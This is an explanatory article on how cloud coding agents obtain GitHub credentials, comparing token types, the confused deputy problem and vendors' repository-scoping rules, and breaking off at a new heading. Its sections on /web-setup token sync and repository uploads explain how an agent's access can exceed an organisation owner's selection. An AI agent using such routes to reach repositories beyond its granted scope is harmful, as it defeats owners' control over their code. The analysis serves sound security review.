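# Permission scoping for AI coding agents that run in the cloud under a user's account

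## Which credentials let a cloud coding agent reach a repository?

A cloud coding agent uses a large language model to work on a developer's software from a provider's servers. It copies the code, edits the copy, runs the tests and sends the changes back for review, even if the developer's laptop is closed. The code is usually stored on GitHub, a website that hosts software in repositories. Each repository holds one project's files and their history, and belongs to a person's account or an organisation's, such as an employer's.

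Much of the code that agents work on is private, and GitHub gives access to it only to those who present a credential. For a program, this is normally a token, a long string of characters that GitHub accepts in place of a password. Permission scoping means deciding which repositories a token gives access to and what its holder may do there. When developers connect an agent, GitHub often shows them a list of repositories to choose from. This list limits the agent's access only if the provider uses certain kinds of token, though developers may naturally assume it always does. Other kinds let the agent reach everything the developer can, including an employer's private code unrelated to the task.

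### From task to pull request

A cloud session is a single run of the agent on the provider's servers, with its own copy of the code. Anthropic describes how a session runs in its agent Claude Code, and most similar products follow the same outline. The developer picks a repository and a branch (one line of versions within the repository) and types a task. The service clones the repository, copying its files and history onto an isolated virtual machine, and runs a setup script if the developer has supplied one. It also sets how much of the internet the machine can reach. Then the agent reads the code, changes it and runs the tests. At a stopping point, it pushes its commits (the recorded changes) to GitHub as a branch. The developer looks over the changes and can have the service open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code, where colleagues usually review it.

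GitHub requires a credential for only some of these steps. Anyone can clone a public repository, but cloning a private one requires a token with read access. The setup script needs a GitHub token only if it fetches something private, such as a shared library in another of the company's repositories, in which case the task needs access to two repositories. Editing and testing happen on the copy and need nothing from GitHub. Pushing requires write access even if the repository is public, and opening a pull request requires a call to GitHub's API. GitHub's finer-grained permission scheme grants these kinds of access separately. Cloning and pushing require the "Contents" permission, changing the files that define automated jobs also requires the "Workflows" permission, and pull requests have their own permission.

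A provider could fetch a read-only token for the clone, discard it, and fetch one with write access when the agent is ready to push. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, Claude Code's hosted service instead lets the agent access GitHub during the session, but the token stays outside the virtual machine and a proxy adds it to the agent's requests.

### Tokens that carry the user's own reach

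OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application sends the user to a GitHub page that lists the requested access. If the user approves, GitHub sends the user back with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for a token. An OAuth app token obtained this way lets the application act as the user.

Scopes, which are named permissions such as `gist` or `notifications`, limit what such a token can do. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that they add nothing to the rights the user already has. Access to private code requires the `repo` scope, which covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, along with collaborators, invitations, deployment statuses and webhooks (automatic notices to other services). It also covers some resources that organisations own, including projects and team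 memberships. The scope has no read-only version. GitHub's advice to developers says that an OAuth app that needs to read a repository's contents must ask for `repo`, and so also gains the power to edit those contents and the repository's settings.

A GitHub OAuth app token cannot be limited to selected repositories. It works wherever the user has access and stops working in a repository when the user loses access there. An organisation can require an owner to approve each OAuth app before it accesses the organisation's resources, but an approved app can then access everything its token allows. GitHub sets no expiry on these tokens, so they last until the customer revokes them. Work done with one appears under the user's name, with no sign that an application did it.

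A personal access token gives a program similar powers, but the user has to create it in GitHub's settings and paste it wherever a program needs it. The older "classic" kind uses the same scopes as OAuth, and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that it can reach every repository its user can reach. Setting an expiry date is optional. GitHub removes classic tokens that nobody has used for a year, but this doesn't affect a token that an agent uses every day.

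A "fine-grained" token is much more restricted. Its creator chooses one resource owner (a personal account or an organisation), selects repositories belonging to that owner, and sets separate permissions for contents, issues, pull requests and so on. An organisation can require approval for each token, and until an administrator approves it, the token can read only public material. Tokens can be created without an expiry date, but GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) introduced a default maximum lifetime of 366 days for organisations and enterprises.

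A developer can give an agent a fine-grained token limited to a single repository, but GitHub lists some limitations. A fine-grained token cannot span several organisations or work for an outside collaborator, someone whom an organisation has let into a repository without making them a member. Freelancers are often outside collaborators, so they have to use a classic token, which has the widest reach. GitHub also caps fine-grained tokens at 50 per user, so making a new one by hand for every session would soon become impractical. With either kind of token, the agent's work carries the name of the person who made the token.

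### Installing an app and authorising it

GitHub prefers services to connect through a GitHub App, which separates two decisions that OAuth apps combine. An account owner installs the app to give it access to certain repositories, and a user authorises it to act on their behalf. People easily confuse the two steps, which may happen within seconds of each other.

When someone installs a GitHub App, they see which permissions it requests and choose whether it can access all repositories or only selected ones. Nearly any user can install an app on their personal account. In an organisation, it is mainly owners who install apps. A repository administrator can also install an app on the repositories they administer if it requests no organisation-wide permissions or repository administration permission, and the owners have not disabled this option. The app stays installed when the person who installed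 it leaves the organisation.

Each user must authorise an app before it can act for them, even if their organisation has already installed it, according to GitHub. A user can also authorise an app that nobody has installed. The app can then identify the user and read public material, but it cannot access private repositories. When GitHub (2026) changed the authorisation page in January, it reported that over half of authorisations only asked to read the user's profile. GitHub had still been warning those users that the app would be able to "Act on your behalf". It now shows the warning only when the app will use resources or make changes for the user, and still shows it for any request for repository permissions.

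A user connecting a coding agent authorises a GitHub App or an OAuth app in the same way, by reading a list on a GitHub page and clicking a button, but the access granted can be very different. A GitHub App can't access any private repository until it has also been installed. If an OAuth app requests the `repo` scope, authorising it grants access to every private repository the user can access, unless an organisation's policy prevents this.

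### The tokens a GitHub App can use

Once an account has installed a GitHub App, the service behind it can work in the account's repositories under the app's own identity. To do so it needs an installation token. GitHub sets out the procedure. The service first signs a short statement of its identity, a JSON web token, with a private key that only the provider should hold. It looks up the number of the installation. Then it sends GitHub a request, which for a session that should edit one repository and open a pull request there might look like this:

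```
POST /app/installations/INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens

{
  "repositories": ["payments-api"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

GitHub returns the token, its expiry time and details of the access it grants. The request can name up to 500 repositories, but the token can include only repositories the owner selected and permissions the owner granted for the installation. The `repositories` and `permissions` fields are both optional, so the simplest request gets the broadest token. Without `repositories`, the token covers every repository in the installation, and without `permissions`, it carries every permission the app has there.

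An installation token expires after one hour, and the service must request another if the session runs longer. Actions taken with the token appear under the app's bot account. The short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token, but not from a stolen private key, which the service uses to request tokens. According to GitHub, the private key gives access to every account on which the app is installed, so a popular coding agent's key gives access to the repositories of all its customers.

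The same app can also act for a user who has authorised it, using a user access token. With this token, GitHub allows an action only if both the user and the app have permission to do it. If the app can write to a repository but the user can only read it, the token allows only reading. If the user belongs to an organisation that has not installed the app, the token gives no access to that organisation's private repositories, whatever the user's role there. According to Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the company's coding agent uses this type of token to clone, push and open pull requests.

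A user access token lasts eight hours by default. It comes with a refresh token, valid for six months, which the app can exchange for new user access tokens without asking the user again. The eight-hour limit therefore restricts someone who has stolen only the access token much more than it restricts the provider, and app developers can opt out of expiry. An optional parameter limits the token to one repository, but GitHub notes that it ignores the parameter when the app or the user cannot access that repository. This seems to mean that a mistaken repository ID yields a token with its full reach, so a provider would be wise to check which repositories the token can access.

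GitHub shows work done through a user access token under the user's picture, with a small badge for the app. Audit logs list the user as the actor and record that an app's token was used. Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, takes the author's name on a commit from its own configuration rather than from the token, so a service can use a bot's token to push commits that bear the user's name.

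A token's opening characters show which of these types it is. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) lists `gho_` for OAuth app tokens, `ghp_` for what are now classic personal access tokens, `ghu_` for user access tokens and `ghs_` for installation tokens. Installation tokens kept their prefix in the change that GitHub (2026) began rolling out in April, which lengthened them from 40 characters to about 520.

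### One task, four different reaches

Suppose a developer has access to 40 private repositories, some personal and some belonging to an employer or clients. The employer's organisation has installed a coding agent's GitHub App on 5 of its repositories, and no other account has installed it. The developer has access to 3 of those 5, and today's task is to fix a bug in 1 of the 3. These counts exclude public repositories because all of these tokens can read them anyway.

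| Credential behind the session | Private repositories within reach | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth app token with the `repo` scope | 40 | Everything the developer can reach |
| Installation token, no repositories named | 5 | Everything the organisation selected |
| User access token | 3 | The overlap of the developer's access and the app's |
| Installation token for the task's repository | 1 | The service's own request |

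The figure of 40 applies only if no organisation has blocked the OAuth app. A classic personal access token with `repo` would reach the same 40 repositories unless an organisation forbids it, and the developer could have limited a fine-grained token to just the 1. The developer may see much the same screen in all four cases, with a box for the task and a menu containing a repository. Claude Code belongs in a different row depending on whether the user connects GitHub in the browser or sends over the login from the command line.

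A session's effective access is the set of operations on repositories that it can cause, directly or through a service. The table counts the repositories a session can reach, but effective access also depends on what the session can do in each one, which differs between rows. The OAuth app token can change the settings of any repository that the developer administers, while the installation token in the request above can change only code and pull requests. Effective access can also be wider than the token's permissions. GitHub runs automated jobs, called workflows, when certain events occur in a repository, such as a push. A workflow job may receive its own token, and GitHub points out that this token's permissions can differ from those of the token that added the workflow file. An agent that can push to a repository may therefore be able to trigger actions that its own token does not allow.

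The OAuth app token covers every repository the user can reach, the default installation token covers every repository in the installation, and the user access token covers only the repositories in both sets. Although the numbers in the table fall from row to row, the installation is not a subset of what the user can reach. Two of its 5 repositories, which might hold payroll code or an unannounced product, are outside the developer's 40. A session that runs on the default installation token can read those two, and can write to them if the app has write permission, even though the developer who started it can't open them in a browser.

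### Rights the user does not have

GitHub does not check whether the person who typed the task may access the repository, because a request for an installation token identifies the app and the installation but not that person. When the token is used, GitHub checks only the app's permissions. The service must therefore check, before it starts a session, whether the user can read the repository and whether they can write to it. One way is to query GitHub with the user's own access token, since the API can list the repositories within an installation that a given user can reach. The result can go out of date. If the organisation removes the developer at noon, an installation token issued at 11:55 still works until 12:55.

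GitHub advises app developers to always use a user access token when an app acts on behalf of a user. Otherwise, the app might let people see or do things that they should not be able to.

Computer scientists call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request, and that the person can get to use that authority for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in its own directory, so the system allowed it to write to files there. The same directory held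 the company's billing file, which ordinary users could not access. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, and because it was, the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

The compiler in Hardy's story had permission, and so, in a sense, did the customer, who was entitled to name a file. According to *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, the fault was that the compiler drew on two sources of authority, one from the user and one from the administrator, and could not keep them apart. A coding service with a default installation token is in the same position. If the organisation has given it access to 5 repositories, including payroll, and a user names the payroll repository, the token works even if the user has no access to it. Hardy's remedy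 was to have the requester pass along the authority to use a file together with its name. A user access token does something close to this, because each request includes the user's own rights.

Narrowing the installation token to a single repository does not solve this problem. If the developer asks for work on the payroll repository and the service requests a token for that repository alone, the session still reaches a repository the developer should not have access to. Narrowing does serve the principle of least privilege, one of the rules for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, so that an accident or error does limited damage. By that standard, the user access token in the example is still too broad, because it reaches 3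 repositories for a bug fix in 1, even though it gives the developer no new access.

So a service can satisfy either principle while failing the other. To satisfy both in the example, it could restrict a user access token to the task's repository. Or it could check the user's rights first and then request an installation token for that repository, with only the permissions that the user has and the job requires. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on the 1975 paper, gives another of its rules as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which means that the system should refuse access when somebody forgets to specify something. GitHub's token request follows this rule in that an app gets nothing the account owner did not grant. But within that grant the default is full access, so a provider that forgets the `repositories` field gets a token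 for all 5 repositories. The organisation's owner can reduce what the installation covers, but that affects every developer who uses the agent there. Choosing a narrower token for one session is up to the provider.

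## What happens when a developer's own GitHub login is sent to the cloud?

Many developers log in to GitHub with its command-line program, GitHub CLI (`gh`), which stores a token on their machine so that they can clone, push and open pull requests from the terminal. Token sync copies that token to an agent's provider for cloud sessions to use. The developer doesn't have to set up a new connection, and the sessions get all the access that the existing login has. For the developer with 40 private repositories, that can mean access to all 40, even though the employer installed the agent's app on only 5.

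In Claude Code, the `/web-setup` command sends a developer's GitHub login to the cloud. Anthropic documents the procedure and how it affects access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic changed the rules for the other way of connecting, and the choice between the two has mattered much more since then.

### What `/web-setup` does

Before running the command, the developer needs to log in to GitHub with `gh auth login` and to Claude Code with a claude.ai account, since a Claude API key isn't enough. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*, Claude Code then reads the token that `gh auth token` prints and, once the developer confirms, sends it to Anthropic, which stores it in encrypted form with the developer's Claude account. Claude Code shows the connected GitHub username and opens the cloud service in a browser. If the developer doesn't have a cloud environment, which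 holds the saved settings for network access and setup, the command creates one. If `gh` is missing or logged out, Claude Code opens the browser sign-in instead of reading the token.

GitHub takes no part in the transfer and shows no page listing the requested access, so the terminal prompt is the developer's only chance to reconsider. If the developer logged in to `gh` through the browser, the token belongs to the "GitHub CLI" entry in their list of authorised OAuth apps, and Anthropic's copy has no separate entry. An organisation that reviews OAuth apps one at a time would therefore be reviewing the GitHub CLI, which its staff may have used for years.

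A browser login with `gh` produces an OAuth app token that by default carries at least the scopes `repo`, `read:org` and `gist`. The `repo` scope gives the token its wide reach. `read:org` lets the holder read the user's organisation and team memberships, and `gist` lets them create and edit gists, snippets of code or text shared through GitHub. Fixing a bug in one repository rarely requires `read:org` or `gist`.

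The token may lack a fourth scope, `workflow`. Without it, GitHub can reject a push that changes the files defining automated jobs. `/web-setup` checks for the scope and, if it is missing, warns the developer but lets them carry on. They can add it with `gh auth refresh -s workflow` and run `/web-setup` again. Anthropic describes no other warning about scopes, including for a token that allows far more than the task requires.

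`/web-setup` sends the same token whichever project the developer has open. Any cloud session they start afterwards can access every repository the token can, even if the Claude GitHub App isn't installed there. The connection also lets the developer use `/schedule` to set up recurring tasks, which can run when nobody is watching. The connection lasts until the developer removes it. A developer who switches `gh` to a different GitHub account has to run `/web-setup` again, because the cloud service still has the old account's token. Revoking the token on GitHub disables both the cloud and local copies, so it also logs `gh` out on the developer's own machines.

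A developer can also log in to `gh` with a personal access token. The cloud sessions would then presumably inherit that token's limits, so a fine-grained token for a single repository would give them access to that repository and no other private code.

Even if the developer's login can reach 40 repositories, Anthropic says that Claude accesses only the one in which the user starts a session, and not any others the user has connected. But users can select several repositories at the start, and Claude Code's change log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that a session can also gain repositories later. An entry from 24 September describes letting users attach a repository from a different owner to a running session, and one from 27 October mentions a step in which Claude itself adds a repository. The range of repositories the credential can reach therefore still matters after the developer has picked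 one.

### A change in the documented rule

Instead of using `/web-setup`, a developer can sign in to GitHub from Claude's website and approve a request on GitHub's authorisation page. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, as it stood on 20 September 2026, a session could access any repository that the connecting GitHub account could see, whichever method was used. Installing the Claude GitHub App on a repository let Claude Code receive notices about pull requests there, but it was "not a session-level access control". To restrict its staff's cloud sessions, a company had to restrict the staff's own access on GitHub, which would also affect their everyday work.

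This rule could easily surprise people. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* (2026) describes a test of the service in late June by an employee of the company, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products. The employee at first assumed that the app's "Only select repositories" setting would limit what sessions could access, and selected 4 repositories. Claude Code's menu still listed others, and the employee was able to start sessions in those too, which cloned the repositories to the virtual machine.

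The author had hoped to use cloud sessions to contain malware. Malicious code on a laptop can spread to everything on it, whereas each cloud session gets a separate machine with a copy of the chosen repository. The test undermined that hope, because anyone who stole Claude's access could reach every other repository. But the author doesn't state whether the extra repositories were private. A session can clone a public repository without any installation, so the test is weaker evidence about private code than it first appears.

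By 23 November, Anthropic stated a separate rule for each method. A session with a browser connection can clone any public repository but can work in a private one only if someone has installed the Claude GitHub App there. A session with a synced token still needs no installation. Under the September rule, the developer in the example could reach 40 private repositories by either method. Under the November rules, the developer can still reach all 40 with `/web-setup`. The browser connection gives access to only 3, assuming that the developer's own rights apply as well as the app's. The employer's list of repositories now limits developers who connect in the browser but not those who use `/web-setup`.

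It is unclear exactly when the service's behaviour changed. The documentation changed between 20 September and 23 November, but it may have been updated before or after the product. None of the additions and changes in the log from 17 September to 10 November introduces the new rule. On 24 September, Anthropic added a display to the GitHub settings page that tells users whether the app is installed and reachable for their account, along with installation steps. Users would need this information much more under the new rule, but the entry doesn't mention a new rule. Anthropic's documentation also doesn't explain why the change was made or what happened to browser connections that users had made before it.

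The older rule is also hard to reconcile with how GitHub Apps work. In September, Anthropic described the browser method as authorising the Claude GitHub App. But neither a user access token nor an installation token gives access to private repositories outside the app's installation. If a browser-connected session could open a private repository where nobody had installed the app, the service must have been using another credential.

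One possible explanation is that the browser sign-in authorised an OAuth app with the `repo` scope. If so, the autumn change could have been a switch to the GitHub App's narrower tokens. Alternatively, the September text may have been too broad, and sessions without an installation could only ever open public repositories. Neither Classmethod's test nor any other source shows which explanation is correct.

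### Moving a session and moving a token

Developers also move work between their machines and the cloud, which is called session handoff. This is separate from token sync, and either can happen without the other. The commands look alike, but they transfer different things and leave the agent with different credentials.

| Action | What moves | GitHub credential afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `/web-setup` | The `gh` token, to the Claude account | The synced token, in every cloud session the developer starts |
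| `claude --cloud` with a task | The task description, and sometimes an uploaded copy of the repository | The Claude account's existing GitHub connection |
| "Continue in cloud" in the desktop app | The local session | The Claude account's existing GitHub connection |
| `claude --teleport` | The conversation and usually the branch, down to the developer's machine | Whatever logins the developer has on that machine |

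`--cloud` starts a new session without the current conversation. The virtual machine normally clones the repository from GitHub at the developer's current branch, so it doesn't get unpushed commits. If the branch isn't on GitHub, the session starts from an earlier pushed commit or the default branch, and the terminal prints a notice. To carry more context across, Anthropic suggests working out a plan locally, saving it as a file in the repository, and pushing it for the cloud session to read.

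Claude Code has no terminal command for sending an existing conversation to the cloud. Classmethod found that `--cloud` could not be combined with `--resume`, which reopens an earlier local conversation. An older shortcut, starting a message with `&`, had also stopped working. In Anthropic's desktop app, however, users can send a conversation to the cloud by selecting "Continue in cloud" from the session menu.

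Anthropic doesn't describe any of these handoffs as copying the `gh` token. But in its advice on sharing sessions, Anthropic warned that they may include code and credentials from private repositories. If an agent on a laptop has read files from a repository that the cloud connection can't reach, selecting "Continue in cloud" may send excerpts from those files along with the conversation.

With `--teleport`, a session moves from the cloud to the terminal. Claude Code checks that the terminal is in the right repository, loads the conversation and fetches the branch. If Claude Code has already condensed a long session, the terminal receives a summary of the earlier messages instead of the originals. The fetch relies on the developer's own Git setup. Anthropic notes that it fails if Git or SSH needs to prompt for a password or a key's passphrase, and recommends loading the key beforehand. The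 terminal gets its own copy of the session, and new work there doesn't appear in the cloud.

Teleporting can therefore widen an agent's access even though no token moves. Suppose the developer in the example has connected in the browser, so the cloud session can reach 3 private repositories. After `--teleport`, the agent runs commands on a laptop where `gh` is logged in with access to 40. How freely the agent can use that login depends on the approvals the developer requires for local commands.

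### Uploading a repository from the developer's machine

With `--cloud`, Claude Code packs up the local repository and uploads it instead of cloning it from GitHub if the repository has no remote copy, or if it is on GitHub without the Claude GitHub App installed. According to Anthropic, this happens even when the developer has run `/web-setup`, although the synced token could have cloned the repository. The condition seems to have changed along with the rule for browser connections. In September, Anthropic described the upload as a fallback for when GitHub access wasn't available, and access didn't depend on the app then.

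The upload contains the repository's history across all branches, plus uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks, so it can include work the developer has never pushed to GitHub. Files that Git doesn't track stay on the machine. The package must be under 100 MB. If the repository is too large, Claude Code tries sending only the current branch and, if that is still too large, a single snapshot of the files without any history. The developer can force an upload by setting `CCR_FORCE_BUNDLE=1`, even when a clone would work.

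Uncommitted changes sometimes include passwords and keys that the developer has entered for testing. On macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials, such as `.env` or `id_rsa`, and lists what it left out. The session still gets the committed version of such a file if there is one. On Windows itself, Claude Code uploads uncommitted changes whatever the file's name, so a live password typed into a tracked `.env` file would reach Anthropic's servers. A password in a file called `settings.py` would presumably be uploaded from any of these systems, because the name doesn't suggest credentials.

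An upload sends much less to the cloud than token sync does, because it puts a single repository into a single session and needs no GitHub credential. But the session can push the results back to GitHub only if the developer's GitHub connection has push access to the repository. For private code outside the app's installation, the November rule suggests that a browser connection would not be enough, while a synced token would work wherever the developer can push. A developer can therefore upload a repository, have the agent change it and push the result to GitHub without the organisation installing the app.

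Leaving a repository off the app's list therefore does not keep its code off Anthropic's servers. A developer with a copy on their laptop could always have sent the code somewhere, but the upload makes sending it part of an ordinary command. An administrator who left a repository out to keep its code inside the company would need another way to enforce that.

The same method works for code on GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosts if the developer forces the upload, but those sessions can't push their results back to the host.

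### Features that still need the app

Auto-fix is one of two features that require the Claude GitHub App even if a developer has synced a token. With auto-fix, Claude watches a pull request and responds when an automated check fails or a reviewer leaves a comment. Installing the app lets GitHub notify Claude Code of these events. Claude replies to reviewers through the developer's GitHub account, so the replies appear under the developer's name, with a label showing that Claude Code wrote them.

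The other is projects, where Claude coordinates several cloud sessions on one body of work and reports back. Anthropic requires the app to be installed on every repository that a project's threads clone, however the user connected GitHub. It doesn't explain why. As a result, work that Claude divides up and starts itself stays within repositories where someone has installed the app, while a session the developer starts may use everything the synced token can reach. A developer may find that Claude can edit a repository in an ordinary session but can't clone it in a project.

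### The case for token sync, and its cost to administrators

Developers who already use `gh` can connect with one command, `/web-setup`. With the browser method, they must arrange an installation on each account or organisation whose private code they want to use, and an owner may have to approve it. This is especially inconvenient for freelancers, whose clients may each have their own GitHub organisation. The `/web-setup` token carries only the developer's own rights, so it can't open the 2 repositories in the example that the employer's installation covers but the developer can't see. This avoids the confused deputy problem. Claude Code's proxy also keeps the token out of the virtual machine.

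Claude Code also requires the developer to confirm the transfer, and warns them if it will replace their existing browser connection. On Team and Enterprise plans, the command is hidden until an Owner of the company's Claude organisation turns on the Quick setup setting. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, preserved on a third-party site, administrators could disable terminal setup, which suggests that the setting was once on by default. By 20 September 2026, it was off by default.

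Turning on Quick setup makes `/web-setup` available, creates a cloud environment for each new member and skips the prompt to install the GitHub App during browser sign-in. An Owner who only wants to spare colleagues a form therefore also allows token sync. Skipping the prompt matters because installing the app makes an organisation's repository list apply to browser connections.

The main objection to token sync is that it lets a developer override a GitHub organisation owner's decision about which repositories the agent can use. For example, the owner might select 5 repositories for the app, perhaps after a security review. If a developer then runs `/web-setup`, the agent can work in every repository in the organisation that the developer can reach. Only the developer sees a confirmation prompt, and they may not know that the owner's list exists or that the command bypasses it.

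Token sync gives a cloud agent the same permissions as the developer, but the developer has fewer chances to notice a mistake than when the agent runs on their laptop. It's reasonable to argue that the list was only meant to limit the app, since the developer can already read and change all 40 repositories, and an agent on their laptop may be able to use the same `gh` login. But on the laptop, Claude Code has a Manual mode in which the developer approves actions as they come up, and cloud sessions don't offer it. In the "Accept edits" mode, according to Anthropic, Claude makes changes and pushes a branch without stopping for approval. A cloud session also continues after the developer closes the laptop.

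The synced token clearly violates the principle of least privilege. Fixing a bug in one repository requires access only to that repository, but the token gives access to 40, including write access wherever the developer has it. `/web-setup` has no step for choosing repositories, so a developer who wants a narrower token has to create it before running the command.

The Quick setup default is a sensible protection, but it covers only people who use their company's Claude plan. The Owner of the Claude organisation controls the setting, and may not own the GitHub organisation that holds the code. Developers on the individual Pro and Max plans can use `/web-setup` without asking anyone. If one of them has logged in to `gh` with an account that can reach an employer's repositories, the synced token can reach them too, unless the employer has restricted that access on GitHub.

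## How do other cloud coding agents decide which repositories a session can reach?

Claude Code's `/web-setup` lets a developer give cloud sessions access to repositories outside those an organisation selected for the GitHub app. With most competing services, someone installs the service's app on GitHub and selects repositories, and sessions stay within that selection. The services differ in whether they also check the permissions of the person who starts a session, and in how much of the selection one session can reach. Some let users add their own GitHub token, which can give a session access to repositories outside the selection. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor and cloud agents, recommended that customers add their own token because its agents' token couldn't handle GitHub issues, which developers use to record bugs and tasks.

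### Whose access counts

Mistral's Vibe Code Web relies on GitHub to check the user's access to each repository. Mistral AI works in repositories with a user access token, so the developer in the running example could use Vibe in only 3 of the employer's 5 selected repositories. If the employer removes the developer from one of the 3, GitHub stops accepting the token for that repository.

OpenAI's Codex uses installation tokens, the other kind of app token. An administrator installs the ChatGPT GitHub Connector, typically on the company's main GitHub organisation, and chooses which repositories to allow. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the tokens are short-lived and have minimal permissions for each operation, and Codex respects the user's existing permissions in the repository. Because Codex uses installation tokens, OpenAI has to check the user's rights itself, and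 it doesn't explain how in its setup instructions.

OpenAI's *Set up the GitHub Enterprise app template in ChatGPT* covers companies that connect ChatGPT to their own GitHub Enterprise host. The administrator supplies credentials for signing users in and the private key that ChatGPT needs to request installation tokens. If no repositories appear, OpenAI advises checking that the installation includes the repositories and that the user can access them. Codex cloud, a related product, may well also compare the repositories in the installation with those the user can access.

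OpenAI's *Admin Setup* is unclear about whether users need access to a repository to read it through Codex. Codex runs tasks in an environment, a saved configuration for a repository, which colleagues can share. OpenAI writes that users who connect to GitHub can create tasks in a shared environment, and that those with access to the repository can also push pull requests from those tasks. Read literally, this might let someone without access to the payroll repository ask Codex to explain its code, even though they couldn't push a change. That would be a confused deputy problem for reading. OpenAI's statement that Codex respects the user's permissions suggests otherwise, but it doesn't specify whether Codex checks them before cloning the repository or only before pushing.

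The connector's selection still matters even if the check works perfectly, because it limits which repositories anyone in the workspace can reach through the connector. OpenAI's *Deploying Codex in Higher Education* (2026) tells universities to allow only the repositories they need for the rollout.

Cursor also combines a GitHub App installation with its own access check. An administrator installs the app on selected repositories, and each user then connects a personal GitHub account. Cursor's *Security overview*, as of September 2026, says that an agent can reach only repositories that the user who started it could already reach. Administrators can also put sensitive repositories on a blocklist and turn on Protected Git Scopes, which stops anyone from starting agents on the organisation's repositories through a Cursor account outside the company.

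Cursor shares installations less selectively. A team can let another team in the same company use its installation, and according to Cursor's *GitHub*, the second team can then use every repository on it. If the general rule applies here, each person still needs their own access on GitHub.

### Write access as a condition for starting

Cursor's check is stricter than the promise suggests, because read access to a repository isn't enough to start an agent on it. *Cursor Cloud + User not able to see the repos*, by gabe_policyme, describes a customer whose colleague couldn't see the company's repositories in Cursor. The colleague had GitHub's Triage role, which lets people manage issues and pull requests but not change code. The customer thought this role should be enough, since another account with full access had set up the connection and would be making the changes.

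A Cursor employee replied that the restriction was intentional. People who start cloud agents usually want to write code and open pull requests, so they need write access themselves. This is the right answer to the confused deputy problem, because if Cursor had done what the customer asked, someone who couldn't change the code could have had an agent change it using the other account's authority.

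Under this rule, even a tester or product manager who only wants the agent to explain some code needs write access. Cursor's employee said that the colleague would need "elevated access". Someone given this access to use the agent can also use it on GitHub without the agent. The employee recommended protecting branches to limit what such users could merge.

GitHub has a similar rule for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. Only users with write access to a repository can set the agent to work there, and GitHub hides everyone else's comments from the agent. Hiding these comments is useful in public repositories, where strangers can often comment.

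### Devin's shared access

As of 3 December 2026, Cognition states that its agent Devin runs ordinary sessions with the GitHub permissions granted to it at the organisation level, "not the permissions of the individual user running a session". Everyone who belongs to both the GitHub organisation and the connected Devin organisation has the same access. In the example, the developer could have Devin work in all 5 selected repositories, including the 2 they can't open on GitHub.

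Cognition checks a person's repository rights when they start a session from GitHub. A comment that begins with `/devin` on an open pull request starts a session only if the commenter has write or admin permission in the repository. The commenter must also have linked their GitHub account to Devin and belong to a Devin organisation with access to the repository. Cognition describes no equivalent check on repository rights for people who name a repository in a prompt on Devin's website. Someone whose `/devin` comment would be ignored because they lack write or admin permission could apparently make the same request through the website.

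Shared access makes sense for sessions that begin automatically, because no person's rights obviously apply to them. It also lets a team rely on Devin behaving the same way whoever asks. For companies that need boundaries between departments, Cognition's *Git Integrations* describes how an administrator on the Enterprise plan can give each Devin organisation its own repositories, either individually or by granting a whole GitHub organisation. The employer in the example could grant the payroll repository only to a Devin organisation for the finance team. It would then have to keep that organisation's membership consistent with GitHub's access lists, which Vibe and Cursor customers don't have to do.

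Google documents Jules, its coding agent, in less detail. Users choose all repositories or specific ones when they connect GitHub. According to Google's *FAQ* as of July 2026, they can change this choice later under Google Labs Jules in GitHub's settings. Jules presumably uses a GitHub App, since an OAuth app doesn't offer such a choice. Google doesn't state which of the app's tokens Jules uses or whether it checks the user's own rights. The developer in the example would get 3 repositories if Jules uses a user access token, or 5 if it uses a default installation token with no separate check.

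### One repository or several

GitHub gives Copilot the narrowest documented reach. By default, it limits the agent's token to the repository where the agent is running, though administrators can supply the agent with further credentials. *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit from GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, says the agent can't access other repositories at all, which is accurate only for the default token.

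Many tasks need something from outside the repository, such as a shared library that the company distributes as a private package. GitHub recommends granting the repository access in the package's settings, so that the repository's ordinary workflow token can download the package. This adds read access to that one package, and GitHub describes the method as more secure than using a long-lived personal access token with permissions across the organisation.

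If the ordinary token isn't enough, a repository administrator can save another credential as an "Agents secret", which Copilot can use during setup and while it works. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in May that organisations can also save these secrets and choose which repositories can access each one. An administrator could presumably store a broad GitHub token this way and remove the one-repository limit for every session in the chosen repositories. Developers who can start sessions but don't administer the repository can't do this.

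A Cursor session can cover several repositories, which Cursor's *Cloud Agents* recommends for tasks that span, for example, a website, its server and a shared library. The agent can look at all the code together and open a pull request in each repository it changes. The user needs read and write privileges to the main repository and any repositories it depends on. Write access seems unnecessary for a library that the agent only has to read.

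A Vibe project can also contain several repositories, but they must all belong to the same GitHub user or organisation. A freelancer with three clients therefore needs at least three projects, which keeps one client's code out of another client's sessions. Mistral doesn't say whether it narrows the token to the project's repositories. If it doesn't, only Mistral's service enforces the separation, and the token can still reach the other clients' repositories.

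Codex and Jules sessions appear to start from a single repository. A Codex administrator selects a repository when creating an environment, and Google says a Jules user picks a repository and a branch for each task. Neither company specifies whether the session's GitHub token would also work in the other connected repositories. OpenAI calls its tokens "least-privilege", which might well mean that each is limited to one repository, but could also mean that each has few permissions across many.

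### Which branches an agent can change

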